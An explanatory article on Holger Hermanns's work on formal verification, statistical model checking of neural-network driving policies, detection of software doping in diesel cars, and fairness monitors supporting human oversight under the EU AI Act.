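# Holger Hermanns on formal verification and the regulation of AI

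## What proofs, tests and monitors can guarantee

Holger Hermanns is a professor of computer science at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany. He works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that every behaviour of a system, as modelled, satisfies a precise written specification of what the system must or must not do. Schloss Dagstuhl (2025), the German informatics centre that he has directed since May 2025, lists wireless bicycle brakes, energy grids and fleets of small satellites among the applications of his research. He told Barbara Steffen in the interview *Let's Talk AI with Holger Hermanns* (2025) that around 2016 he began to study what he calls perspicuity, which is whether people can understand the complex software around them. That work grew into CPEC, a research centre in Saarbrücken and Dresden that aims to keep society in "well-informed control" of computerised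 systems. The German research funder DFG lists him as CPEC's spokesperson until December 2024. He also works with lawyers, psychologists and philosophers on what explanations software should give of its behaviour, whether or not it uses AI. His usual example is the diesel emissions scandal, which did not involve AI.

Hermanns thinks the goal should be to make AI trustworthy, whereas much public discussion asks how to make people trust it. A system is trustworthy if there are good grounds for trusting it, whatever its users feel. Trust itself is largely subjective, he told Steffen, and can be baseless, as when people trust an app because a celebrity recommends it. He also cited psychological studies suggesting that people tend to trust computers more than they trust other people, and that an explanation does not necessarily raise their trust. Put simply, he said, people seem to trust a system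 more when it is more mysterious. A developer trying to maximise trust might therefore do best to explain nothing.

The European Union's AI Act says that high-risk AI systems, such as software that decides on admission to higher education, must meet strict requirements. Hermanns supports the Act and works with lawyers on what its requirements, including human oversight, mean for developers.

### Four kinds of evidence

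One of Hermanns's examples is a hypothetical electric bicycle charger with open software that its owner could change, perhaps to stop at 70% of a full charge so that the battery lasts longer. A careless change could overcharge the battery and start a fire. Hermanns would like owners to be able to submit their altered code to a verification tool and receive a proof that the charger still stays within its safety limits. He added that the technical questions behind such a tool are still far from resolved.

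Model checking is a common way to obtain such a proof. The engineer describes the system as a set of states with transitions between them and writes the requirement as a logical formula. A program then explores the states systematically and, if the system can violate the formula, returns a counterexample showing where, as the review *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* explains. For the charger, a state might record the current, temperature and level of charge. A successful check covers every sequence of events that the model allows, including those no tester would think to try.

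Formal verification is hard to apply in practice. In *Verification, Testing, and Runtime Monitoring of Automotive Exhaust Emissions*, Hermanns, Biewer and colleagues (2018) point out that it needs the code or a formal model, and carmakers rarely release either. The number of states also multiplies with every variable, so ten variables with ten values each already give ten billion combinations.

Statistical model checking avoids that explosion by giving up certainty. A computer runs the model many times, with new random events each time, and counts how many runs meet the requirement. The result is an estimated probability with a margin of error and a confidence level, for instance that the charger overheats in 8% of sessions, plus or minus one percentage point, at 95% confidence. The computer never has to store all the states, so it can check even an infinite model.

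Testing needs no model of the system's inner workings. An engineer can test a charger by plugging in a battery. If the battery overheats, the charger is faulty, but a normal result covers only that charging session. Falsification automates the search for faults, using a program to look for an input that makes the system break its specification. Hermanns and co-authors used it in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) to make tests of real cars more effective. Finding no such input doesn't prove that the system meets its specification, because an untried input might still break it. In principle a complete set of tests would show whether the system meets its specification, and Hermanns and colleagues describe an algorithm that generates one for cars. They call this a purely theoretical result, since the set may contain infinitely many tests.

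A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system's behaviour while the system is in use. It works under real conditions, including those that the model omits and the tests don't cover. However, its result applies only to the current run, and it detects a problem such as an overheating battery only after the problem has started.

None of these methods can supply the specification. A charger that never charges anything satisfies the rule "never exceed the safe temperature", so somebody has to add that the battery must eventually fill up, and decide how soon. Hermanns and colleagues compare a car's emissions on a standard test drive with its emissions on similar drives. Someone must first choose the standard drive, a way of measuring similarity, and the acceptable difference in emissions. The researchers describe these choices as a contract between manufacturer and user, parts of which could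 one day move into the regulations. Mathematics can then show whether the car keeps to the contract, but whether the contract is sensible is a political question.

### A neural network at the wheel

Neural networks make this harder because nobody writes their rules down. By 2020, researchers could prove some properties of a single network decision, with one input and one output. But a network that steers a vehicle makes hundreds of decisions in a row, with random events in between. In *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020) conceded that guarantees for whole systems of this kind were "far out of reach" and proposed a statistical method instead.

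Their test case was Racetrack, originally a pencil-and-paper game. A car has to cross a grid from a start line to a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step the driver picks one of nine accelerations, which change the horizontal and vertical speeds each by −1, 0 or 1. The road is slippery, so there is a 20% chance that the acceleration fails and the car keeps its old velocity.

A car with velocity (2, 0) moves two cells to the right per step. If the driver picks the acceleration (−1, 1), the velocity becomes (1, 1) with probability 0.8 and stays at (2, 0) with probability 0.2. The driver could also pick any of eight other accelerations. Mathematicians call this mixture of choice and chance a Markov decision process. There is no single probability of a crash, because it depends on which accelerations the driver picks.

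The network fills that gap by choosing the action. Let T(s, a) stand for the probabilities of the possible next states when the driver takes action a in state s, and let π(s) be the action that the network returns in state s. Replacing a with π(s) gives T(s, π(s)), which depends on s alone. Only chance now determines the next state, so the process is a Markov chain. A computer can simulate it by querying the network, drawing a random number for the slippery road, moving the car, and repeating until the car crashes or reaches the goal. This does not require looking inside the network, so a certification authority could examine a network that a manufacturer hands over, provided that the authority has a model of the task.

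How many runs does it need? Let p be the true crash probability and p̂ the share of crashes in n independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance of a bad estimate:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of ε = 0.01 at 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) = ln(40) is about 3.689. Dividing by 2ε² = 0.0002 gives 18,445 runs. This number does not depend on the size of the map, but halving the error takes four times as many runs because the formula squares the error.

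This figure holds whatever the true probability is, but in practice fewer runs can be enough. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, used the same error and confidence, but with a tool that varied the number of runs from case to case. Networks that nearly always crashed or nearly always arrived were quick to assess. Half-trained networks, which sometimes crashed and sometimes arrived, took longer.

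The 2022 study estimated the crash risk separately for each starting cell and coloured the map accordingly. The crash probability was mostly below 0.1 on the smallest of three maps, but it exceeded 0.5 over significant parts of the track on the other two, even with the best networks that training had produced. The 95% confidence level applies to each cell separately, so on a map with hundreds of cells a few estimates may well miss by more than the stated margin. The team then raised the chance of a failed acceleration from 20% to 50% and compared one network with the best possible driver, which they could compute exactly by conventional model checking. This comparison lets an inspector distinguish bad driving from risk that no driver could avoid. The network did about as well as the best possible driver only near the goal line.

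They measured the chance of reaching the goal here, because a car could avoid every crash by standing still. A charger that never charges poses the same problem.

The maps also revealed faults hidden by the average score, the usual measure of training progress. Between the 70,000th and 90,000th practice drives, one network's average score rose slightly, but its chance of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 25%. Hermanns told Steffen that machine-learned systems in general are extremely good at optimising for the average case, and that where this is not enough, he wants strict rules to protect people who are not average. His colleagues also based a training method on the finding. The project page *Deep Statistical Model Checking* describes "evaluation stages", which interrupt training at regular intervals, locate the regions where the network does badly and direct further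 practice there.

### From a toy racetrack to current systems

The method scaled well to larger maps. In the 2022 study, the largest map had almost 150 million states, and the computing time per starting cell grew only in proportion to map size. The networks themselves were tiny, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and fewer than 6,000 adjustable numbers in total.

The need for a formal model of the problem limited the method's use. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that the method treats the network as a black box, but that the model must be executable and most AI researchers have only a simulator. *PyDSMC* (2025), by Gros, Hartmanns and others in the group but not Hermanns, presents a tool that removes this requirement. It works with any simulator built to Gymnasium, a widely used programming standard, and PyPI, the public repository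 for Python software, lists a release from March 2026. Without a formal model, however, there is no exact best driver to compare against.

The team tried the tool on eight standard tasks. In one, an agent has to cross a grid while avoiding moving obstacles. It never collided with anything, but it reached the goal in only 49% of runs. The long average run length showed that this was because the agent often stood still until time ran out.

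*PyDSMC* distinguishes two kinds of "95% confidence". The most common statistical methods reach 95% only on average over the possible true values, and fall short for some of them. Methods that Gros and colleagues call sound, such as Hoeffding's inequality, guarantee 95% in every case they cover, but usually need more runs. Gros and colleagues recommend sound methods for safety-critical uses, although the tool uses the common ones by default. A regulator who receives a figure with "95% confidence" would have to ask which kind of method produced it.

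Even a sound figure accounts only for sampling error. If 20% of accelerations fail in the model but half fail on the real road, more runs will bring the estimate closer to the wrong number. Racetrack has no other traffic or changes in weather, and the network receives the car's exact position and speed, which a real car has to infer from cameras and other sensors. Gros and colleagues list these restrictions and leave camera images and incomplete information to later work. Replacing the formal model with a simulator does not help, since a simulator also contains assumptions about the world, and they may be harder to find.

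Rare disasters are a further difficulty, because an estimate with an error of 0.01 cannot distinguish a car that crashes once in 10,000 trips from one that never crashes. Reducing the error to 0.0001 would take about 184 million runs by the formula above.

That might be practical on Racetrack, because each query to the network took between one and four milliseconds. Large language models are far slower. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026), by a different group, applied statistical model checking to a simulated population before and after giving a single member a language model. The study accepted a fairly wide margin, so twenty runs were enough. They took about 2 seconds without the language model and 8,917 seconds with it. At that pace, 18,445 runs one after another would take about 95 days.

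## Diesel emissions: what an official test misses

The software behind the diesel scandal beat an official test for years, even though it contained no neural network. Before selling a new model in the European Union, a carmaker had to have the model's emissions measured in a laboratory. The car stood on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn on the spot, while a driver followed a prescribed speed profile. Until the scandal, the EU used only one such profile, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which sets the car's speed for each of its 1,180 seconds.

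The test cycle was public, so engineers could write software that recognised it. Biewer, Baum and colleagues, including Hermanns, call this a trivial programming task in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023). In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of having done it. In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (2026), the English High Court judge Sara Cockerill described how the engine detected the test, controlled its emissions very well while the test lasted, then switched to a mode with much worse control. The pollutants at issue were nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm human health. One common technique for reducing them, feeding exhaust gas back into the engine, tends to raise fuel consumption.

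Hermanns and his co-authors call this software doping, meaning hidden functions that a manufacturer puts into software against the interest of its users or of society. A printer that rejects another company's compatible ink cartridges is a milder case. Unlike an ordinary bug, doping is deliberate. In *Software Doping*, a doctoral thesis that Hermanns supervised, Biewer (2023) compares the diesel cars with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flawed control system caused two crashes. He argues that Boeing betrayed the public's trust in its competence, while Volkswagen betrayed trust in its good intentions. A company has good reason to look for its own bugs, but outsiders have to look for doping, usually after the product is on sale and without access to the code.

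Hermanns told Steffen that many systems without AI are also too complex to understand fully, and diesel cars are his main example. How their software worked stayed hidden, and years later courts were still trying to decipher it. He also criticised the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the German authority that investigates such cases. Its experts can measure exhaust, but in his view they "don't know much about software analysis and verification". However, German officials did get some code analysed, by their own staff or by others. Kable (2019), in *Reports Suggest Audi Used Four Defeat Devices in V-6 Diesel*, cited German media reports that the transport ministry had identified up to four defeat devices in the software of one Audi engine.

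### Robust cleanness

A tester needs a definition of "clean" software to detect doping from the outside. *Is your software on dope?* (2017) proposed a series of formal definitions that concern only what the program does, not what the manufacturer intended. The simplest requires equivalent standard inputs to produce the same output. A clean printer, for example, prints a document equally well with any compatible cartridge.

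That definition fails for diesel cars. If the only standard input is the official test, a car that cleans its exhaust during the test and nowhere else counts as clean, as *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) points out. Robust cleanness closes this gap by extending the requirement to drives that resemble the test. Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, spell out the underlying contract in five parts:

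- StdIn, the set of standard inputs, here the speed profile of the NEDC
- d_In, a distance between inputs, here the difference in speed
- d_Out, a distance between outputs, here the difference in NOx emissions
- κi, the largest input distance at which a drive still counts as close to the standard
- κo, the largest output distance that the contract allows for such a drive

Let i be a standard input with output o, and i′ another input with output o′. For a system that always responds to the same input in the same way, robust cleanness requires at every time k:

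if d_In(i[j], i′[j]) ≤ κi for all j ≤ k, then d_Out(o[k], o′[k]) ≤ κo

While the driver's speed stays within a threshold κi of the standard speed profile, the emissions have to stay within a second threshold, κo, of the standard result. Biewer gives the example of a car that emits 80 mg of NOx per kilometre on the NEDC but 240 mg/km when driven 5 km/h slower throughout the same cycle, which he would count as a violation.

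A real car never emits exactly the same amount twice, so the full definition compares sets of possible outputs. Every result possible on the standard drive must have a close counterpart on the nearby drive, and every result possible on the nearby drive must have a close counterpart on the standard one. Testers can find violations only of the second requirement, because a result that has not appeared in a finite number of tests might still appear in the next one.

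Another gap in the definition is that it requires nothing of a car outside the tube. A manufacturer who knew that κi was 15 km/h could switch off the emissions cleaning when the car's speed differed from the test's by 16 km/h. Widening the tube would bring in drives on which even a car without cheating software pollutes more, for instance because it accelerates harder. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) therefore recommends leaving out test drives whose higher emissions have a physical explanation, and describes 15 km/h and a timing difference of 2 seconds as reasonable limits. Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns suggest that manufacturers could advertise their thresholds so that buyers can compare cars.

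The group also tested real cars on a dynamometer. Using a modified version of the NEDC, Biewer found that a Nissan was not robustly clean. In the 2020 study, one car's NOx emissions rose sharply in the final, faster part of the cycle, although the testers had left that part unchanged. The researchers found no physical explanation and took the measurements as clear indications of doping.

### Searching for a dirty drive

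The tube contains far too many speed profiles to try them all, and the method of 2019 left open which ones to choose. Biewer and colleagues choose them by falsification. Each profile w gets a score that measures its distance from a violation:

R(w) = κo − |o_NEDC − o(w)|

Here o_NEDC is the car's result on the standard cycle and o(w) its result on profile w. A score of 30 means that the emissions could move another 30 mg/km away from the standard result before breaking the contract. A negative score is a violation. The search then runs as follows:

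1. Start with a speed profile w inside the tube.
2. Derive a new profile w′ from it, also inside the tube.
3. Score both and compute α = exp(−β(R(w′) − R(w))), where β is a positive number that sets how strict the search is.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is smaller than α, continue with w′. Otherwise keep w.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the score is no longer positive or after 3,000 rounds.

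If the new profile has a lower score, meaning it is closer to a violation, α is greater than 1 and the search always accepts it. Otherwise the search accepts it with probability α. With β = 0.1, for example, a step from a score of 30 up to 40 gives α = exp(−1), or a 37% chance. Accepting some higher scores helps the search move on from profiles where every small change makes the drive cleaner, although a much dirtier drive exists elsewhere in the tube.

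When the search finds no violation, it returns the lowest score it found. The car's true safety margin is at most that score and may well be smaller.

Running 3,000 NEDC drives on a dynamometer would take 41 days without a break, and rental companies usually forbid such tests. Biewer and colleagues would not trust a simulation supplied by the manufacturer either, so they proposed to record ordinary drives, build a simple model of the car from the data and search the model for a violation. A tester then only has to drive the profile the search found. If the real car doesn't behave as predicted, the tester adds the new measurements to the model and searches again.

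### Two Audis

The team tried the first half of this procedure on two diesel cars, an Audi A6 Avant from 2020 and its successor from 2021. They recorded six drives on public roads, two with the older car and four with the newer one. The model predicts the NOx emissions at a given speed and acceleration by averaging the emissions from all recorded seconds in which the speed was within 2 km/h and the acceleration within 2 m/s² of those values.

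The speed threshold κi was 15 km/h. The team set κo to the difference between the EU's laboratory limit of 80 mg/km and its road-test limit, which was 168 mg/km for the older car and 120 mg/km for the newer one. All figures in the table except those in the last row are in mg/km of NOx.

| | 2020 car | 2021 car |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted on the NEDC | 86 | 9 |
| Allowed difference κo | 88 | 40 |
| Resulting limit | 174 | 49 |
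| Worst nearby drive found (predicted) | 182 | 11 |
| Score of that drive | −8 | 38 |

The search thus found a violation for the older car. (The paper prints 84 and 172 instead of 86 and 174, but only 86 fits its reported score of −8.) The older car would have passed if the contract had allowed a difference of 100 mg/km instead of 88. For the newer car, 100 searches found nothing worse than 11 mg/km.

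All of these emissions figures are predictions. Biewer and colleagues left driving the two profiles with the real cars to future work. The model is also crude. Its prediction for steady driving mixes in seconds of brisk acceleration and braking, since an acceleration of 2 m/s² adds about 7 km/h every second. The model also lacks memory, which is needed to recognise a test cycle. If the older Audi had contained a device like Volkswagen's, its real NEDC result could have been far below 86 mg/km, and a model built from road drives would not have shown it. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether the search works than of whether Audi cheated.

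The road drives are better evidence about the cars. On one drive that met the EU's conditions for a road test, Biewer measured 215 mg/km for the older car, well above its limit of 168. A valid drive with the newer car gave 30 mg/km. The model of the newer car is based on only three of its four drives. Emissions were much higher on the other drive, when the car was cleaning its particulate filter and NOx adsorber, though Biewer was not certain that this was the cause. He adds that this drive would still have met the limit of 120 mg/km if it had been a valid test.

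### From the laboratory to the road

The team made these recordings with LolaDrives, a free phone app it developed. The app reads the car's sensors through a cheap Bluetooth adapter in the diagnosis port, and a runtime monitor checks during the trip whether the drive still meets the official conditions for a road test. Four of the six Audi drives failed to meet them, two because the driver had not accelerated enough in town, one because the adapter broke down before the car had covered enough motorway, and one because the start and end points differed too much in altitude. LolaDrives lets ordinary owners check their cars without laboratory equipment, but it relies on sensor readings that pass through the manufacturer's own electronics.

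The EU has also replaced the NEDC with a more realistic laboratory cycle and added tests on public roads. Biewer and colleagues point out that the new laboratory cycle is still a single scenario. The road tests are harder to cheat because no two drives are alike. But a car's own software could in principle check the same conditions as LolaDrives and weaken the emissions controls once a trip no longer qualifies as a valid road test.

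EU law had banned "defeat devices" all along, with narrow exceptions, but what counts as one is still in dispute. About 1.6 million owners have sued a range of carmakers in England, alleging such devices, though none identical to Volkswagen's. According to Cockerill, the claimants' reading would make a car illegal if it recirculated slightly less exhaust for a moment or two at −10°C, while some manufacturers' reading came close to allowing anything as long as the car passed the test. A contract with explicit thresholds would let lawmakers choose a point between the two.

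The judgment of July 2026 was much closer to the manufacturers' position. According to the summary of the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense the test and be intended to make the emissions control work differently when it does. Proof that the cleaning works less well outside the test is not enough, so a violation of robust cleanness, which ignores intentions, would not establish a defeat device in England. The court added that even under a broader definition, claimants would usually need test data as well as desktop analysis, so a prediction like the one for the older Audi would be unlikely to be enough. It rejected most of the main allegations but ruled against a few devices in Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën cars. The claimants' lawyers were considering an appeal and called the interpretation significantly narrower than elsewhere in Europe,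 according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026).

### A right to look inside

External tests can show that a car behaves suspiciously, but the reason lies in its code. Hermanns wants people to have a right to inspect the software "that influences us and the things we own". People who buy a car or an electric bicycle own the machine but not its software, which they usually aren't allowed to inspect. Hermanns told Steffen that a bicycle charger could be programmed to charge less well once the two-year warranty runs out, and the owner would have no way of knowing.

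He would let owners change the code as well as inspect it, as in the example of the charger that stops at 70%. When Steffen objected that this could create new safety risks, he replied that a verification tool could rule out dangerous changes. Someone other than the owner would presumably have to set the safety limits, since an owner who could also edit the specification could make any change pass verification.

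Steffen also asked whether open source would make attacks easier. Hermanns replied that secrecy is a poor defence and that open code helps people find and report faults. He is most interested in attacks "that are already in the system". In the diesel case the manufacturer was the attacker, and hiding code from outsiders does not protect against an attack by the manufacturer. His answer is weaker for faults that outsiders could exploit before anyone repairs them, particularly in devices that rarely receive updates.

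Hermanns is blunter about trade secrets, calling it "a gross mistake" that intellectual property rules keep owners from inspecting software. This doesn't address the concern of a company that has spent years tuning an engine and fears that competitors will copy it. Inspection by an authority bound to confidentiality would meet much of this concern, but it would require the software expertise that he finds lacking at the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt. Companies can also claim secrecy too broadly. Before the English diesel trial, carmakers wanted to keep parts of the written pleadings from the public, but a judge found "no proper justification" for the redactions, according to Mondaq's *English court gives green light for public to access unredacted pleadings*.

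Hermanns pursued the charger idea in POWVER, short for "Power to the People. Verified.", a project for which the European Research Council granted him 2.4 million euros over five years. In an early announcement by Software-Cluster, a German industry network, he said that battery users want control over their devices, but that the devices must not endanger anyone. According to the announcement, the project might verify, for example, that a battery lasts more than four and a half years in normal use, or that 20 minutes of charging are enough to ride 20 kilometres in 80% of cases.

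The project's stated aim was to show that such verification is feasible for open software in safety-critical devices, with a proof of concept in electric mobility, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, which covers the months to August 2021, lists contributions to charging standards for light electric vehicles and tools for testing the components. The team also built and verified an electrically assisted dandy horse, an early kind of bicycle without pedals. Other results were less closely related to the original example, including the diesel tests, LolaDrives and a method for planning the power use of small satellites. The satellite work won a follow-on grant for commercial use, according to Saarland University's *ERC Proof of Concept Grant LEOpowver* (2021). The report does not list the verification tool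 for altered charger code, which was still an open research problem when Hermanns spoke to Steffen three years later.

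## University admissions: a fairness monitor for human overseers

The search that finds dirty drives can also find unfair decisions about people. In their 2023 paper, Biewer and colleagues apply it to an invented university that uses software to score applicants for a PhD in computer science. The software uses the rank of each applicant's last university, their latest grade average and their standardised test result to predict how well they will do. An employee called Unica rejects everyone whose score is below a threshold, unless she finds something wrong with the score. The researchers based the example partly on a real algorithm for PhD applications, which the University of Texas was giving up in 2020.

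Because such software is high-risk under the EU AI Act, Article 14 requires human oversight. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its results, override them and stop it. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to be discriminated against. Unica has 4,096 applications to deal with. Checking each by hand for unfairness would be tedious and error-prone, and would use up much of the time the software saves.

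### Real and invented applicants

Biewer and colleagues call a system func-fair if the difference between two people's results stays within a bound set by how different the people are. The idea comes from robust cleanness, which compares other drives with the official test. A university has no standard applicant, so func-fairness starts from each real applicant instead. For every real applicant i and every possible applicant i′, it requires

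d_Out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(d_In(i, i′))

Here P is the scoring software. As with the cars, d_In and d_Out are distances, but d_In is now the distance between two applicants and d_Out the distance between their results. The function f sets the largest acceptable difference in results for a given distance between applicants. The fairness contract consists of d_In, d_Out and f.

Most of the possible applicants the monitor uses for comparison are invented, because if it compared real applicants only with each other, it would detect an unfair score only when somebody similar happened to apply. Some invented applicants will be implausible and cause false alarms. Biewer and colleagues accept this because a competent overseer can dismiss a false alarm but can't act on a case the monitor doesn't flag.

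For each pair, the monitor computes a fairness score:

F(i, i′) = f(d_In(i, i′)) − d_Out(P(i), P(i′))

As in the diesel case, a negative score is a violation, and the monitor searches for the invented applicant with the lowest score. It divides that score by the difference the contract allows, so Unica can compare cases. She sees the software's result for the real applicant, the fairness score, and the invented applicant used to calculate it.

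The monitor must be able to run the software on many invented applicants, but it doesn't need the software's code. It also relies on the software always giving the same applicant the same result. A language model whose answers vary between runs would need a more general definition.

In the university example, three of the 4,096 applicants get a negative fairness score. One is Alexa, whose low score from the admissions software would mean rejection. Her invented counterpart differs from her only in coming from the university ranked one place below hers, yet the software scores him high enough to pass. Unica looks into it and finds that mainly people of colour attend Alexa's university, which is not true of the other one. The monitor produced the comparison but has no data on race, so Unica has to work out what the difference might mean.

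Func-fairness also catches scores that are too generous. Another applicant receives an average score despite a grade average of 1.8 and only 13% in the test. His counterpart scores much lower, and Unica rejects the applicant.

### John and Synclair

Biewer and colleagues give a numerical example using a simpler system, also invented, that scores job applicants. Each applicant has five marks between 0 and 1, for education, experience, personality, mental ability and special skills. The software converts each mark into a subscore of at most 0.2 and adds the five subscores. The distance between two applicants is the square root of the average squared difference between their marks.

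An applicant called John has 0.2 for skills and 0.5 for everything else. Synclair, an invented applicant, has 0.13 for skills and otherwise the same marks, so the distance between them is √(0.07² / 5) ≈ 0.0313. The software gives John 0.67 and Synclair 0.49, a difference of 0.18, because the skills subscore jumps from 0.01 to 0.19 just above a mark of 0.13. Biewer and colleagues assume that such a large jump is unfair.

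An older definition of fairness, the Lipschitz condition that Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, would miss it. This condition allows the results to differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the applicants. Biewer and colleagues want to tolerate small jumps. In another version of the system, for example, raising the skills mark from 0.19 to 0.20 adds 0.03 to the result. Tolerating that jump requires a multiple of about 6.7, which also allows the large jump.

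Their own function f changes the multiple with the distance:

- f(d) = 0.001 + 8d for distances up to 0.01
- f(d) = 0.001 + 4d for distances above 0.01 and up to 0.1
- f(d) = 0.001 + 2d for larger distances

| | Small jump | Large jump |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in skills mark | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Distance between applicants | 0.0045 | 0.0313 |
| Difference in results | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Allowed by the fixed multiple | 0.03 | 0.21 |
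| Allowed by f | 0.037 | 0.126 |

For John and Synclair, the fairness score is 0.126 − 0.18 ≈ −0.054. Dividing by 0.126 gives about −0.43, so their results differ by 1.43 times the allowed amount.

Under this f, the allowed difference drops from 0.081 to 0.041 at a distance of 0.01, which is odd because a slightly less similar applicant then has to get a more similar result. Biewer and colleagues offer the function only as an illustration and say a real one would have to be more sophisticated.

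### Reading the score

A negative score proves that the software violates the chosen contract, but not that it discriminates, because there may be a good reason to treat two similar people differently. Biewer and colleagues think that no formula can fully capture what counts as a good reason, so they want a human to decide.

A positive score doesn't prove fairness, just as an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that a car is clean. The size of the score can also mislead. The search begins by comparing John with himself, which gives a score of f(0) = 0.001 before division, and only a lower score can replace it. If the search finds nothing lower, the monitor divides 0.001 by f(0) and reports 1, the best possible score. If it finds a score of 0.0009 for someone as far from John as Synclair, it reports 0.007, which looks almost unfair. Biewer and colleagues warn that the tool must not give the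 impression that a system is proven fair to somebody merely because no counterexample has been found.

They recommend no default contract, although the choice affects which applicants the monitor flags. Someone at the university would have to decide how many places in the ranking count as much as one grade point. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) similarly ask whether an employer's overseer would have to accept a definition of fairness set by the hiring system's provider, such as minimum selection rates for minority groups. If the software company also chose f, Unica would be checking the company's product against the company's own idea of fairness.

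The monitor checks only for unfairness to individuals that the software itself introduces. If applicants from poorer districts have lower test results because their schools were worse, software that gives similar scores for similar results can be func-fair and still reject most of these applicants. Biewer and colleagues suggest logging the fairness scores to see whether some groups get negative ones more often, but in this case no fairness score would be negative.

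Detecting such gaps takes statistics over many decisions. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, present a tool from Saarbrücken for this purpose. It uses RTLola, the monitoring language behind the LolaDrives app. An overseer can set it to raise an alarm when the acceptance rates of two groups differ by more than a threshold ε:

|P(accepted | group 1) − P(accepted | group 0)| > ε

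With ε = 0.1, acceptance rates of 45% and 30% would trigger the alarm. The team tried the tool on the Google Play Store's content moderation in December 2025. The share of automated decisions stayed above 90% for Italian and English content, but for German it often fell below 80% on weekdays and came close to 100% at weekends. The tool can evidently reveal a pattern nobody had specified in advance, but this experiment doesn't show whether it helps overseers make better decisions.

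Any such statistic can be wrong by chance, especially early on. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of monitor. The first gives an estimate that is correct with high probability at any given moment, and the second gives estimates that are, with high probability, all correct throughout the run. Someone who watches a dashboard all year needs the second, stronger guarantee, because a 5% risk of error at each reading makes a few wrong readings likely.

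### Conditions for effective oversight

Even a perfect monitor only tells Unica where to look. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risks reliably:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what follows from it. If the admissions office ignored Unica's corrections, she would have only "pseudo-options".
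- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the risk and about how to reduce it.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk. A racist overseer could use the power to override scores against people of colour.

The monitor mainly improves Unica's knowledge and gives her no extra authority or motivation. It could save her time, and Sterz and colleagues suggest that a tool of this kind might pick out applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair, leaving fewer cases to review. This monitor can't do that, because a positive score doesn't establish that an evaluation was fair.

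The university also has to design her job well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls job design a critical but overlooked part of oversight. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict when the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable. Accountability can also backfire, because an overseer who has to file a report on every override may let a bad result stand.

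Article 14 reflects the conditions on power, knowledge and self-control, but barely addresses intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe its list of requirements as "a loose collection of items". The article specifies a stop button but is vague about how well overseers must understand the system's limits. It names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but not exhaustion or other biases. It requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output but doesn't mention its input, although Unica could hardly judge Alexa's score without knowing how the ranking affects it.

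Evidence on how overseers behave in practice is mixed. In an experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow recommendations from a discriminatory AI as from one programmed to be fair. In interviews, participants put their company's interests before fairness. A monitor might have helped them notice the discrimination, but it would not have changed their priorities.

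*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) gives more reason for optimism. According to NERDS, the Copenhagen research group behind it, human recruiters produced candidate lists with better gender fairness than an AI system did, and humans and AI together produced the fairest lists. It helped when recruiters looked at the AI's recommendations before searching by hand. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers might do the reverse and form their own view before seeing the AI's output. The tasks differ, though, since the recruiters were looking for more candidates, while Unica has to judge an existing score.

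Biewer and colleagues planned user studies in which people would make hiring decisions with and without the monitor. *Taming the AI Monster* (Baum, Biewer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the framework a year later, but the group does not appear to have published results from any such study. It is therefore still unknown whether the monitor improves anyone's decisions.

### Responsibility without control

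Hermanns told Steffen that software that screens university applicants must not discriminate, but that current AI technology makes this "almost impossible to achieve". He therefore argues for human oversight. If a qualified person oversees the system, responsibility can pass to that person. Familiar legal arrangements, such as insurance that compensates people for wrong decisions, then work again, even though the technology is as flawed as before.

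Unica could be blamed for errors she could not prevent. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so. Hermanns's list of open questions includes when overseers are actually responsible and how they would know it.

Sterz and colleagues offer a partial answer. They argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Appointing Unica is therefore not enough to make her responsible, because the university must also give her the means to do the job. If the university meets the same conditions, it shares the responsibility. But this is a moral claim, and they caution against using it as a blueprint for law. A court or an employer could still blame an overseer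 who never had a real chance to reduce the risk. Insurance has limits for applicants too, since nobody compensates Alexa until someone notices that her score was wrong.

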